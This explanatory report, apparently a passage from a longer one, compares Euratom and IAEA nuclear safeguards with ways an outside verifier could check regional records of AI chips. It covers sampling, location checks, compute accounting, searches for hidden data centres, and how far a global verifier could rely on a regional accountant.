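Euratom's inspectors in Britain came from many countries and answered to the Commission, but the ONR inspectors who replaced them work for a British public body. The old argument for trusting Euratom, that its members watch each other, therefore no longer applies to Britain. The IAEA also accepts national systems in Canada and Japan, and both countries have received the broader conclusion.

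The British government planned for ONR to meet the IAEA's requirements first and to match Euratom's coverage later. This sequence suggests Euratom had been doing more than the IAEA needed, which fits Euratom's wider task of checking that operators use material as they declared.

When plutonium went from Sellafield to Germany before 2021, Euratom held the accounts at both ends and could compare them itself. Now ONR holds the British accounts and Euratom the EU ones, so neither can reconcile them alone and errors may take longer to find. The arrangement does help the IAEA, because a false entry would match the other side's records only if both bodies cooperated.

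Britain is an imperfect test because it has nuclear weapons, so the IAEA draws no broader conclusion about it that the change of inspectorate could have put at risk. Lithuania, which gained Euratom inspectors instead of losing them, is a better comparison. The IAEA first drew the broader conclusion there for 2003, the year before the country joined the Union, and has drawn it every year since, with Euratom's inspectors at work. This shows that the IAEA could reach its conclusion before a regional inspectorate arrived, but one small country with two large reactors, both now shut, cannot show that Euratom makes no difference to the quality of the evidence.

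## What could an outside verifier check in a regional AI chip record?

An outside verifier could already check a region's declared number of AI chips by sending inspectors to count a random sample. Within about a year, it could probably also check roughly where the chips are. Checking what a government does with its chips if it is determined to cheat is still a research problem, and finding small undeclared data centres may be even harder.

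AI chips are processors that train and run AI models by doing huge numbers of simple calculations at once. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), such as NVIDIA's H100. Compute is the processing power they supply. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) measures it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

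Suppose a chip averages 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second during training. Reaching 10²⁵ operations then takes 2.5 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds, or about 290,000 chip-days. A cluster of 10,000 chips would take 29 days, and a cluster of 1,000 would take about nine and a half months.

### What the record would hold

A full regional record would have an entry for every chip, from its arrival in the region until its owner scraps it or sends it elsewhere:

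| Entry | What it might contain | Nearest thing in Euratom's accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Model, serial number, and a code for checking the chip's built-in cryptographic key | Batch identity and composition |
| Owner | The company that owns the chip and the one that runs it | The operator |
| Location | Data centre and server rack | Material balance area |
| Transfers | Date, sender and receiver | Inventory change report |
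| Use | Customer, hours and kind of work | The operator's declared use |

Al Ramiah and colleagues want a global chip registry and rules requiring sellers to check who their buyers are. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) would ask only organisations with large amounts of compute to declare what they own and how they use it. They think a chip-by-chip registry would help but is not strictly necessary.

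The entries on how chips are used would be the most sensitive. Baker and colleagues' scheme would require developers to declare their training code, data and model weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. A regional body that stored copies would be an obvious target for thieves. It could instead store a hash of each file, a short code that changes if the file is altered. The verifier could then check whether a model that a developer hands over later matches the one declared.

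No regional body appears to keep an AI chip record today. The US export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), has licence applications and export filings that show how many chips exporters have shipped over time, but not how many are at a site now. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes that BIS set up a central registry of serial numbers and owners. Data centres with one special BIS authorisation must already keep inventory logs and report twice a year, which is the closest existing practice to the accounts that nuclear plants send to Euratom.

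A verifier could check even less in records of how chips are used. Ansari (2026) found in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that compute rules in the European Union, the United States and Britain have all relied on figures that developers report themselves, and that none of the three has an independent technical way to check them. Inspectors have checked Euratom's accounts for decades, while the case for checking chip records rests on proposals, small trials and calculations.

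### Counting the chips

A stock of chips has no equivalent of material unaccounted for (MUF) because chips, unlike plutonium, are counted in whole units. If a region declares 100,000 chips and inspectors find 99,000, measurement error cannot explain the gap, and someone must account for the other 1,000.

The verifier does not need to count them all. With the IAEA's sampling formula, a 95 per cent chance of detecting 1,000 missing chips among 100,000 takes

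n = 100,000 × (1 − 0.05^(1/1,000)) ≈ 299.1,

or 300 random checks, compared with 106 for the store of 200 plutonium cans. For a large stock, the number of checks is roughly three divided by the share of items missing, so a region with a million chips, 10,000 of them missing, would also need about 300.

How many missing chips should worry the verifier? Nobody has agreed on a significant quantity of chips. One way to choose a number is to ask how long the missing chips would take to reach 10²⁵ FLOP at the speed assumed above:

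| Chips missing from 100,000 | Checks for 95% detection | Time to reach 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2,952 | about 8 years |
| 1,000 | 300 | about 9½ months |
| 10,000 | 30 | 29 days |

A larger diversion of chips matters sooner and is easier to find. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues on similar grounds that auditors need not check every chip, because a data centre that can train a leading model needs so many.

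The 300 checks have to cover the whole region. Suppose the 100,000 chips are in 50 data centres of 2,000 each, and all 1,000 missing chips came from one centre. Inspectors who checked 30 chips at each of ten randomly chosen centres would almost certainly notice the theft if they visited the right one, where half the chips are gone, but they would have only a 20 per cent chance of visiting it. To raise that chance to 95 per cent, they would have to visit 48 centres, so sampling greatly reduces the number of chips they must check but hardly reduces their travel.

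Avellar and Grunewald suggest instead that the verifier pick serial numbers at random and give owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby office, such as an embassy. Meeting the short deadline is meant to show that the chip was in the country when the request arrived. This evidence is weaker in a region with open land borders, because a chip hidden across the border, a day's drive away, could still arrive in time.

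They expect little disruption because data centres already replace broken chips. In one fleet of 1,056 GPUs, staff replaced about 0.45 per cent a year. At that rate, a region with 100,000 chips would replace 450 a year. One round of 300 requests would add two-thirds to that number, and a round every quarter would nearly quadruple it. The burden would be light only in a much larger region or with smaller samples.

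An owner could also hide sales by reporting chips as broken. If it sold 200 chips abroad and recorded them as failures, the total would not look odd. Baker and colleagues propose tracking chips from manufacture to destruction, which would let the verifier ask to see any failed chip or proof that it was destroyed.

### Is it the right chip?

An inspector counting servers may mistake fakes for real ones. In a 2026 indictment, American prosecutors alleged that three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro conspired to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald's account, the scheme replaced equipment that had already left with non-working replica servers bearing the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant posed as an assistant from the site's law firm during the inspection.

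Reading serial numbers would only be a first screening. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking that equipment works, and they consider cryptographic proof from a powered-on chip stronger still. The inspector would send the chip a random number, and the chip would sign it with a secret key it has carried since manufacture, which a sticker cannot do. But an empty server could pass the number over a network to the real chip in another country, so the inspector would have to cut the server's outside connections first or time its answers.

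If someone extracted a chip's key, a fake could sign in its place. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, regard this as the main security problem for remote location checks. Ansari doubts that even a government could extract keys on a large scale, because probing thousands of chips one at a time in a specialised laboratory would be implausibly expensive. He worries more about a backdoor inserted during design or manufacturing, which would affect a whole production run. Random sampling would not reveal it, since every chip in the sample would have the same flaw.

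### Checking where a chip is

The simplest method is for inspectors to count the chips in a data centre and install cameras to show that none leaves. Scher and Thiergart think this could start immediately if governments granted access. Camera footage can be misleading, as it can at nuclear plants, and Avellar and Grunewald warn that AI could now generate a convincing live feed of a data centre that does not exist.

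A cheaper method uses a chip's reply time to limit how far away it can be. A landmark server, a computer at a known place, sends the chip a random number and times the signed answer. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200,000 km a second, so if the answer arrives after 10 milliseconds, the round trip was at most about 2,000 km and the chip is within about 1,000 km of the server.

A chip's quick reply to a landmark is good evidence that the chip is nearby, as long as the verifier makes cautious assumptions about signal speed, but a slow reply doesn't show that it is far away, because anyone can add delay. A verifier who assumed the speed of ordinary internet routes might conclude that a chip replying in 10 milliseconds was within 500 km. A smuggler with a private fibre link, which is faster, could produce the same reply time from 1,000 km away. The safe limit is 1,500 km, based on the speed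 of light in a vacuum. A circle with that radius covers many countries, so the landmarks would have to be close to the data centres. A reply within one millisecond puts the chip no more than 150 km away, even on the cautious assumption.

Researchers have built a rudimentary version of location verification for the H100, and NVIDIA has confirmed that it is developing its own. In March 2026 the US House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Chip Security Act, which would require some form of location verification for exported AI chips. Two estimates of the cost differ, though both are small compared with the price of the chips. Ansari reports less than $1 million for setup and maintenance over several years, while Avellar and Grunewald, drawing on the same study, give that figure for the software alone and add $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for landmark servers.

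This method works only once a chip is running and connected, so it misses chips in warehouses and on lorries. The verifier would also need to run at least a few of the landmark servers itself, because a regional body that ran them all could report any reply time it liked.

### Checking what a chip is doing

Iraq made plutonium by putting undeclared fuel through a declared reactor. The AI equivalent would be a declared data centre that trained an undeclared model between its declared jobs. Baker and colleagues propose to catch this with compute accounting, which checks that the operator's declared jobs add up to approximately all the work the chips did.

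Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, which gives it 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. The operator declares jobs that used 6.9 million and reports that chips were idle or under repair for the other 300,000. The verifier has to establish that those chips were not in use, and that the declared jobs needed as many hours as the operator claimed. An operator could overstate a real job's usage by declaring 1,000 chip-hours for work that took 800.

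If measurement error means the verifier can estimate the work only to within 5 per cent (an invented figure), then 360,000 chip-hours in that month are in doubt, equivalent to 500 chips running continuously. Across a region of 100,000 chips, the same bias would leave the work of 5,000 chips in doubt. Baker and colleagues define large-scale AI as the use of thousands of chips for several months, so an undeclared project of that size could go undetected within the measurement error, just as stolen plutonium can go undetected within MUF.

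Researchers have proposed several ways to narrow the margin, including rerunning part of a training job. Training changes a model's weights in a long series of small steps, and developers save copies along the way. The verifier picks a random stretch between two saved copies, starts from the first, trains on the declared data and checks whether the result matches the second. If a developer had invented 5 per cent of the stretches, 59 random reruns would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. Reruns need a computer that both sides trust with the developer's secrets. Results do not repeat exactly, and a developer might construct false records that pass. Reruns can also confirm only the work that the developer declared.

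To find undeclared work, the verifier needs evidence from the machines. Baker and colleagues describe three sources:

- The chip itself could sign a record of each job. Existing security features were not built to withstand a hostile owner, and if they proved too weak, replacing them would be costly: 4 million H100s at $30,000 each come to $120 billion.
- Network taps could copy a sample of the data that chips exchange. To see all of it, engineers would have to redesign proprietary hardware next to the chips.
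- Sensors could record power use and similar signals. If a declared job ran more slowly than it should, or used more power, the chips might have been doing something else.

Newer work addresses parts of this problem. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that would capture a cluster's network traffic so that both sides could rely on it in later checks, but the design is only schematic. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) concerns the electric current a chip draws, and cites recordings from NVIDIA H200 chips in which training is hidden inside work declared as serving (answering users). This is the right kind of test, because an operator who wanted to cheat would try to make one job look like another.

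Ansari cites earlier tests in which classifiers used power and network measurements to identify AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model. The data centre operators in those tests were not trying to deceive anyone, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against operators who are. Even at 95 per cent accuracy, a classifier would mislabel about 500 of every 10,000 jobs, and inspectors would have to follow up each false alarm.

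Scher and Thiergart instead favour limiting what the chips can do. Groups of, say, 128 chips would have fast connections within the group and very slow ones outside it. The slow links could carry the text of users' questions and answers, but not the far larger flow of data that chips exchange when they train a big model together. An inspector could examine the cables without seeing any code. Ansari notes that Al Ramiah and colleagues doubt such limits will be useful for long, because newer training methods need about a hundredth of the bandwidth.

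People may be the best source available to a verifier now, and whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini, any of whom might report a breach or contradict a colleague in an interview. But a government could limit a secret project to a few loyal staff, and it may need fewer people as AI takes over more of the work.

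Ansari rated the readiness of 20 mechanisms in April 2026. These are the ones that matter most for a regional record:

| Check | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| Inspectors visit the data centre | Deployable now |
| Registry of chips | Near-term: needs engineering but no basic research |
| Location from reply times | Near-term |
| Telling training from other work by power and network patterns | Deployable where the operator cooperates, near-term where it does not |
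| Work meters built into the chip | Needs research and development |
| Rerunning samples of training | Needs research and development |

The ratings are one author's reading of published work, made without access to secret or proprietary projects. Other researchers have reached similar conclusions. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that the vast majority of their methods needed years of research, and Baker and colleagues thought in 2025 that a cheater could probably evade both the chip-based and the device-based methods until researchers made substantial progress. Ansari cites an estimate that meters in the chip would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to get enough new chips into use. Scher and Thiergart stress that physical access can make up for some of these weaknesses if governments let inspectors in.

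### Chips that never enter the record

A region could keep accurate records of 100,000 chips while holding 20,000 unrecorded ones in a warehouse. The verifier's best evidence of those would come from the companies that make the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that one company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory AI chips need, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines.

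Suppose manufacturers report shipping 130,000 chips to a region, and the region's record shows 10,000 sent on to other regions, 5,000 scrapped and 100,000 still in use. The record doesn't account for the other 15,000. Euratom controls the figures at both ends of a shipment inside the EU, but a region that imports its chips would not. Tracing chips after they reach the region is harder. A few big distributors sell to many scattered resellers, and Avellar and Grunewald warn that companies can forge documents and hide behind complicated ownership.

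Chips already in use pose a separate problem, like the one the IAEA had with North Korea's first declaration. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed about 1.1 million to China and the rest to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. It located the buildings for only about 3 million chips, or 15 per cent of the total. Epoch AI looked only for large sites and used public sources, so a verifier with legal powers should do better.

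Satellites can help inspectors check the largest sites, which Epoch AI recognised by their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable detection at about 10 megawatts, enough to power some 10,000 H100s. The 1,000 missing chips in the counting example would use only about one megawatt. Inspectors could check 300 serial numbers and discover that the chips were missing, but they would have little chance of finding them.

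Electricity records may reveal smaller sites, but factories and weather-forecasting centres also use a lot of power. Ansari found no published estimate of how often such checks would raise a false alarm. Baker and colleagues treat satellites, power data and searches for hidden sites as supplements to tracking the chips, because a government could put a data centre underground or spread it over many buildings. Scher and Thiergart also prefer tracking the chips.

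If tracking worked for every new chip, a verifier would need to do only one large search for hidden chips, at the start of an agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten think tracking is technically feasible today, but they leave out the legal, commercial and political obstacles, which would be considerable for a regional body.

### Where chips stop resembling uranium

Eight kilograms of plutonium will still be a significant quantity in 20 years, because the physics of a bomb does not change. The equivalent number of chips keeps falling as chips get faster and developers learn to train models with less computation. If the requirement halved every year, a verifier that began by looking for 1,000 missing chips would be looking for 125 after three years, and would need about 2,370 checks instead of 300 for a 95 per cent chance of detection. A hidden site with 125 chips would need about an eighth of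 a megawatt of power. This is why Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden data centres to fail before the other controls do.

Computation also leaves no residue like the uranium particles and plutonium that IAEA inspectors sample. A chip that trained a forbidden model last month looks the same as one that sat idle. Without a record made at the time, a verifier can only look for indirect traces, such as electricity bills, staff recollections, or the model itself, which the developer may have copied abroad and deleted. Usage records are therefore much less useful if a region starts keeping them late, and a broken sensor leaves a gap that later inspections cannot fill. Chips emit no radiation either, so radiation detectors at borders will not catch them.

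For a regional accountant, the largest difference between chips and plutonium is that chips can be used remotely. A government has to get hold of plutonium to use it, but a developer in one region can rent chips in another and receive the finished model over the internet. The chips never move, so checks on their identity and location would show no discrepancy. The record would have to name the customer as well as the owner, and the data centre would have to know who the customer really was.

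A developer could also split up a training run. Ansari cites a calculation that BLOOM, an AI language model trained with 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP, could in theory have been trained in 58 separate pieces of 10²² FLOP each, small enough to stay under a reporting threshold. Start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (weights) on computers scattered across continents. One such project, INTELLECT-1, needed to synchronise its machines only once every 38 minutes. It is unclear whether scattered training can keep up with the best models.

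Matching records between regions would help the verifier, as it does with shipments of nuclear material. The region that supplied the chips would report the chip hours it sold abroad, the customer's region would report the hours its companies bought, and the verifier would compare the two. If a developer rented 3,000 chips in each of two regions under different company names, both records could be correct and complete, and neither region's accountant would have reason to suspect a single run on 6,000 chips.

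## When should a global verifier rely on a regional compute accountant?

A global verifier could leave most of the routine counting of AI chips to a regional compute accountant, as long as it could test the results itself. It should not rely on the accountant to find out whether the region has unrecorded chips. Writers on AI agreements disagree about how much a verifier should delegate. Few of them discuss regional bodies, but their arguments about national regulators and rival powers carry over fairly easily.

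### The case for reliance

A verifier cannot check records that nobody keeps. *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, Lee and Hedlin's commentary on the September 2026 summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, points out that AI companies in the United States and China do not give their governments the information that a channel for reporting AI incidents would need. No federal law specifically requires American companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. China's government has more power over its companies but divides oversight among several agencies. An international inspectorate cannot order a company to keep records or penalise one that refuses, but a regional body with powers like Euratom's could do both.

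According to *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), companies that rent out computing power already have most of the non-confidential data needed to tell whether a customer is training a model or serving users, and how much compute the job has taken. A regional accountant could collect these data under its own confidentiality laws and pass on only what the verifier needed, so fewer people would see customers' business plans and spies would have fewer copies to steal.

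Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, describes subsidiarity as the principle that authority should sit at the lowest level at which it can function effectively. For chip records, that level might well be the region. Regional inspectors would know the local resellers, and a country with two data centres could share inspectors with its neighbours. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites a count of public cloud data centres that found them in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered GPUs. Most governments therefore have little reason to train their own chip inspectors.

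Repeating every inspection would also take a lot of staff time. Suppose a region has 50 data centres, and each needs a three-day visit by four inspectors every quarter. The accountant would spend 2,400 person-days a year on these visits, and a verifier that repeated them all would spend another 2,400. If the verifier instead joined a random 25% of the accountant's visits, it would spend 600.

These are good reasons to think a regional accountant would be competent and cheap, but they do not show that it would report a violation by one of its member governments.

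### The case for independence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold for extra duties. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than people until it can be done safely. The group expects each of the two leading countries to assume that the other is hiding chips.

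Under the draft, governments would have 120 days to register every cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips, and would have to update the register at least every 90 days. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP could start only after on-site American and Chinese inspectors had both approved them in writing. A joint technical body would coordinate the work, but the two governments would verify in parallel. A broken chip would count as working until the technical body certified its destruction, so an owner could not hide a sale by reporting the chip broken.

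The politics of late 2026 give some support to this suspicion. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reported that the United States and nine partners, including Britain, Japan and India, had agreed to protect AI supply chains together and to stop the theft and smuggling of sensitive technology. Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning responded that China opposed closed and exclusive groupings. News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) reported that an American official expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign a week later.

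If the Commission signed and also kept the EU's chip accounts, China could reasonably ask whether a partner in an American-led group would report a violation at an American company's data centre in Ireland. The Commission might well report it, but China would have no way of knowing. Dean Rusk had the same difficulty in the 1960s, when he trusted Euratom but could not see how to convince 120 other countries to trust it.

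Parallel verification by two rivals has weaknesses too. Under the draft treaty, a council approves challenge inspections, which are searches of suspected sites. The council initially consists of the United States and China and decides by consensus, so each country appears able to block a search of its own territory. Other governments would depend on a technical body whose head the two powers appoint.

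The argument for a global verifier reaching its own conclusions is strongest for the United States and China. Gomes cites an estimate that in 2025 the United States had roughly three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China about 15 per cent. An accountant for any other region would cover part of the remaining tenth. Checking the two leaders more heavily than other countries would make technical sense, though Washington and Beijing would probably disagree.

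### Auditing the accountant

The verifier could also concentrate on whether the accountant does its job. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, works this way. Reviewers from other member governments study a country's laws, visit its regulators and banks, and judge whether the rules work in practice, without rechecking the banks' transactions. The Task Force publishes the results and keeps public lists of countries with serious weaknesses.

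Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a worldwide pause on large training runs, borrowing from anti-money-laundering controls and taxation. Verification would come after the fact, as in a tax audit. Belfield goes further in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposing an international agency to monitor national AI rules and a linked agreement under which countries without a certified system could not import advanced chips.

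Under his proposal, chip exporters could stop selling to a region that had lost its certificate. The IAEA has no such sanction. It can report a state to the Security Council, but a permanent member may veto any response. The threat of losing chip imports would have little effect on a country that made its own chips. It might also be too severe to use, since a certifier that could only approve a region or cut off its chips would be tempted to overlook moderate failings.

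An audit can reveal that an accountant has too few inspectors or never visits certain data centres, but it is much less likely to reveal that a competent accountant has suppressed one result. Suppose the accountant's staff discover missing chips at one of 50 data centres and file a false report. Auditors who read ten of the 50 reports have a 20 per cent chance of opening the false one, and even then it would look like the others. They would have to visit the data centre to find out that chips were missing.

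Peer reviews are also slow, and the number of chips that matters keeps falling. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which it drops to a third each year. If this continued and reviews came every five years, about four chips could do what had taken 1,000 at the previous review.

Auditing is therefore a good way to decide how much to rely on an accountant at first. In the 1990s, the IAEA proposed a questionnaire with a similar purpose for national accounting systems, but the agency continued to make its own measurements of material.

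### What governments and AI companies' staff proposed in 2026

Diplomacy in 2026 produced channels for talking about AI but little on inspection. Trump and Xi agreed in September to set up an AI safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). VOA reported that by mid-November the two countries still had no working mechanism for notifying each other of serious incidents and relied largely on direct contact between senior officials.

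At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Chip records would help little in checking that promise, because a chip does the same calculations whether or not an officer reviews the result.

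Proposals from outside government go further. In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling on the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. The think tank IFP, which describes the letter, recommends that the US use its dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, and that countries with national AI institutes jointly develop the technical capacity.

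Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, group the possible verification methods into oversight, proof and infrastructure. They conclude that finding arrangements both countries would accept will take more research and testing. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that inspections to enforce American export controls could start sooner and serve as a trial for later agreements. Such a trial would test the equipment well but shared inspections less well, because the United States would set the terms.

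### Six conditions from the European case

The IAEA can share work with Euratom and still reach an independent conclusion because it has several ways of testing what Euratom tells it. Each has a possible equivalent for chips:

| Condition | In Europe | For AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Access to raw data | Batch data, inspection reports and working papers | An entry for each chip, with its location and user |
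| Own random selection | A draw that Euratom cannot steer | The verifier draws the data centres and serial numbers |
| Authenticated instruments | Cameras and seals that show tampering | Signed chip replies and traffic records sent straight to the verifier |
| A right to act alone | "Essential and urgent" work without Euratom's consent | Visits that the accountant cannot veto |
| Evidence from outside the region | Satellite images, trade records, intelligence | Manufacturers' shipments, images, whistleblowers |
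| A separate published conclusion | The IAEA's own yearly conclusions | The verifier's statement beside the region's finding |

A global verifier would need chip serial numbers as well as regional totals. Suppose a company secretly sells 2,000 chips and fills the gap in its declaration with the serial numbers of 2,000 chips that a sister company has declared in another region. Both regions' totals would match their deliveries, but comparing the serial numbers would reveal 2,000 duplicates. The verifier would also need a code for each customer that is the same in every region, so that it could notice a developer renting 3,000 chips in each of two regions. The codes help only if the accountants find out who really owns each customer.

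The data must also arrive promptly. At the speed assumed earlier, 1,000 chips that left a region's record just after a quarterly update could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 29 days, two months before the next update. The draft treaty deals with this by requiring 14 days' notice of every transfer and the technical body's approval. Governments could meet the condition on raw data now, because it needs no new technology.

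An operator could refill cans of plutonium before an inspection, but borrowed chips will not match because each chip has its own serial number and key. Random selection therefore matters more for data centres than for individual chips. If the accountant picks ten of 50 data centres each quarter, it can keep the verifier away from one of them indefinitely. If the verifier draws the ten at random, it has a 59 per cent chance of reaching that data centre within a year and an 83 per cent chance within two. Letting the verifier choose places almost no burden on the region, so a refusal would be suspicious.

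Authenticated instruments are much further off. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes that the verifier capture, hash and timestamp a data centre's traffic, and that the operator later show that its declared work matched. If only the accountant held the hashes, it could replace a false record and its hash together, so the verifier needs its own copy as soon as the equipment produces them. One 32-byte hash a second is about a gigabyte a year for each data centre, and it discloses practically nothing about the model. Dong argues more generally in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that modern cryptography can prove to outsiders that something happened without exposing a model's weights or data.

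A region might adopt weaker equipment than a treaty verifier needs. Ansari notes that a domestic regulator has quite different needs from a verifier. A regulator mainly has to catch companies that cheat, whereas a verifier must allow for a government that helps them. Until equipment can withstand a government's attempts to cheat, the verifier should treat the accountant's findings on chip use as claims still to be tested.

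The 1973 agreement's exception for essential and urgent work is a precedent for the right to act alone. For chips, that right should include visits to undeclared buildings, which Europe's states accepted only in the Additional Protocol, and with limits. Using the right also requires trained staff. Lee and Hedlin put the annual budget of the main US federal agency for testing AI at $15 million, against almost $90 million for Britain's AI Security Institute. A verifier funded at the American level might have the right to inspect but few inspectors to send.

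Evidence from outside the region should be easier to get for chips than for nuclear equipment, at least at first. Belfield writes that many steps in the AI supply chain depend on one to three companies, while each type of controlled nuclear-related equipment has between six and 59 manufacturers. But most of those chip companies are in the United States or countries close to it. A Chinese government would doubt their shipment figures, and figures from Chinese chipmakers would not be outside evidence about China. Intelligence can fill some of the gap, preferably from two governments that distrust each other rather than two allies, although Baker and colleagues observe that it is harder for third parties to verify.

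No amount of outside evidence can make a verifier certain. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, lists the greater difficulty of proving negative claims among the main challenges. For example, a region can show an inspector 100,000 chips without proving that it has no others.

The last condition, that the verifier publish a separate conclusion, would take few resources but may be the hardest for governments to accept. If the verifier only endorsed the accountant's report, readers could not tell who had checked what. The verifier's conclusion should state how many chips and data centres its own inspectors checked and list any places they could not enter. Publishing a disagreement with the accountant might make the region less cooperative, but keeping it private would leave other governments with only the region's finding and no more reason to trust it than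 before.

### An unrecorded data centre

Suppose a region's accountant reports 100,000 chips and no discrepancy, but manufacturers' figures suggest that 15,000 more chips arrived and stayed. A rival government then gives the verifier a satellite image of a new building that isn't in the record. The building has enough cooling for about 12 megawatts, which could support some 12,000 H100s. The region replies that the building houses a weather-forecasting computer and that the missing chips are in resellers' warehouses.

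How much should the accountant's clean report reassure the verifier? Assume, with invented numbers, that the verifier had put the chance of a large hidden data centre at 10 per cent, and that such an image would turn up 80 per cent of the time if there were one and 20 per cent of the time if there weren't. The image raises the chance to

(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.20) ≈ 0.31.

The balanced accounts do not change that figure, because they would balance whether or not the building held chips. If the accountant had honestly searched the region, with a 50 per cent chance of finding such a site, finding none would lower the figure to about 18 per cent. An accountant that looks for hidden chips is therefore more useful to the verifier than one that only keeps books, provided the verifier has reason to believe that it looked.

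What happens next depends on the verifier's rights:

| | Weak rules | Strong rules |
|---|---|---|
| Records it receives | Regional totals | An entry for each chip |
| Whom it may ask | The accountant | The accountant, owners, chip sellers and power companies |
| Where it may go | Declared data centres, on agreed dates | Any building, at 24 hours' notice |
| What it may conclude | Whether the accounts balance | Whether the record is correct and complete, or that it cannot tell |

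Under the weak rules, the verifier writes to the accountant and learns a month later that the building's owner has declared no AI chips, which it already knew. It cannot ask the resellers which chips they hold. When it requests a visit, the region offers one on day 60, led by the accountant, with the verifier's staff observing. If the building did hold 12,000 chips, they could have reached 10²⁵ FLOP in 24 days and 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the visit. The owner would also have had time to replace them with ordinary servers, and computation leaves no dust for inspectors to sample. The verifier concludes that the region's 100,000 declared chips are accounted for. This is true but covers only declared chips, just as the IAEA's reports on Iraq before 1991 were true but covered only declared fuel.

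Under the strong rules, the verifier first buys its own satellite image, because the rival might have altered the one the rival supplied. It gives the region three days to explain and asks the manufacturers for the serial numbers of the 15,000 chips. It then asks the resellers to produce a random sample of those chips. The power company's records show a steady load day and night, which fits either a weather computer or AI training. On day six the verifier gives notice, and its inspectors enter the building the next day.

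The inspectors do not need to see the forecasts or anyone's data. If a tenth of the hall's 1,500 servers contain AI chips, opening 29 at random gives the inspectors about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of these. They have still arrived late, because by day seven 12,000 chips could have done almost 3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a third of the EU's threshold but well over the limit in the draft treaty.

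If the visit shows that the hall contains a weather computer, the verifier says so publicly and closes the question about the building. It still cannot conclude that the region's record is complete, because the 15,000 chips remain unexplained unless the resellers produce them. The rival government may therefore be right about the region even though it was wrong about the building.

If the inspectors find 12,000 AI chips, the verifier publishes its conclusion that the record was incomplete, and 3,000 chips are still missing. It also has to work out whether the owner deceived the accountant or the accountant helped. One clue is whether the accountant had seen the power records and never asked about them. Until the verifier knows, it should stop counting the accountant's checks towards its own conclusions and do more checks itself. Similarly, the European Protocol limits IAEA inspections only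 while Euratom keeps its side of the arrangement.

The region might also refuse entry. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could define refusal as a violation in itself, or that other governments could presume that the refusing party was hiding something. The verifier could report that it was unable to verify the record, without having to prove that the chips existed. Inability to verify is also the test for action by the IAEA's Board under the 1973 agreement. A region with an innocent secret, such as a military weather service, could avoid such a report by covering equipment or letting inspectors look at the racks without turning anything on.

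A government could abuse strong rules by making accusations to get inspectors into a competitor's data centre or to disrupt its work. Requiring unanimous approval for each visit would prevent this but would give the suspect's allies a veto. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council vote to stop it. For chips, the verifier could also publish how often each government's tips had proved wrong, and ask for better evidence from those with a poor record.
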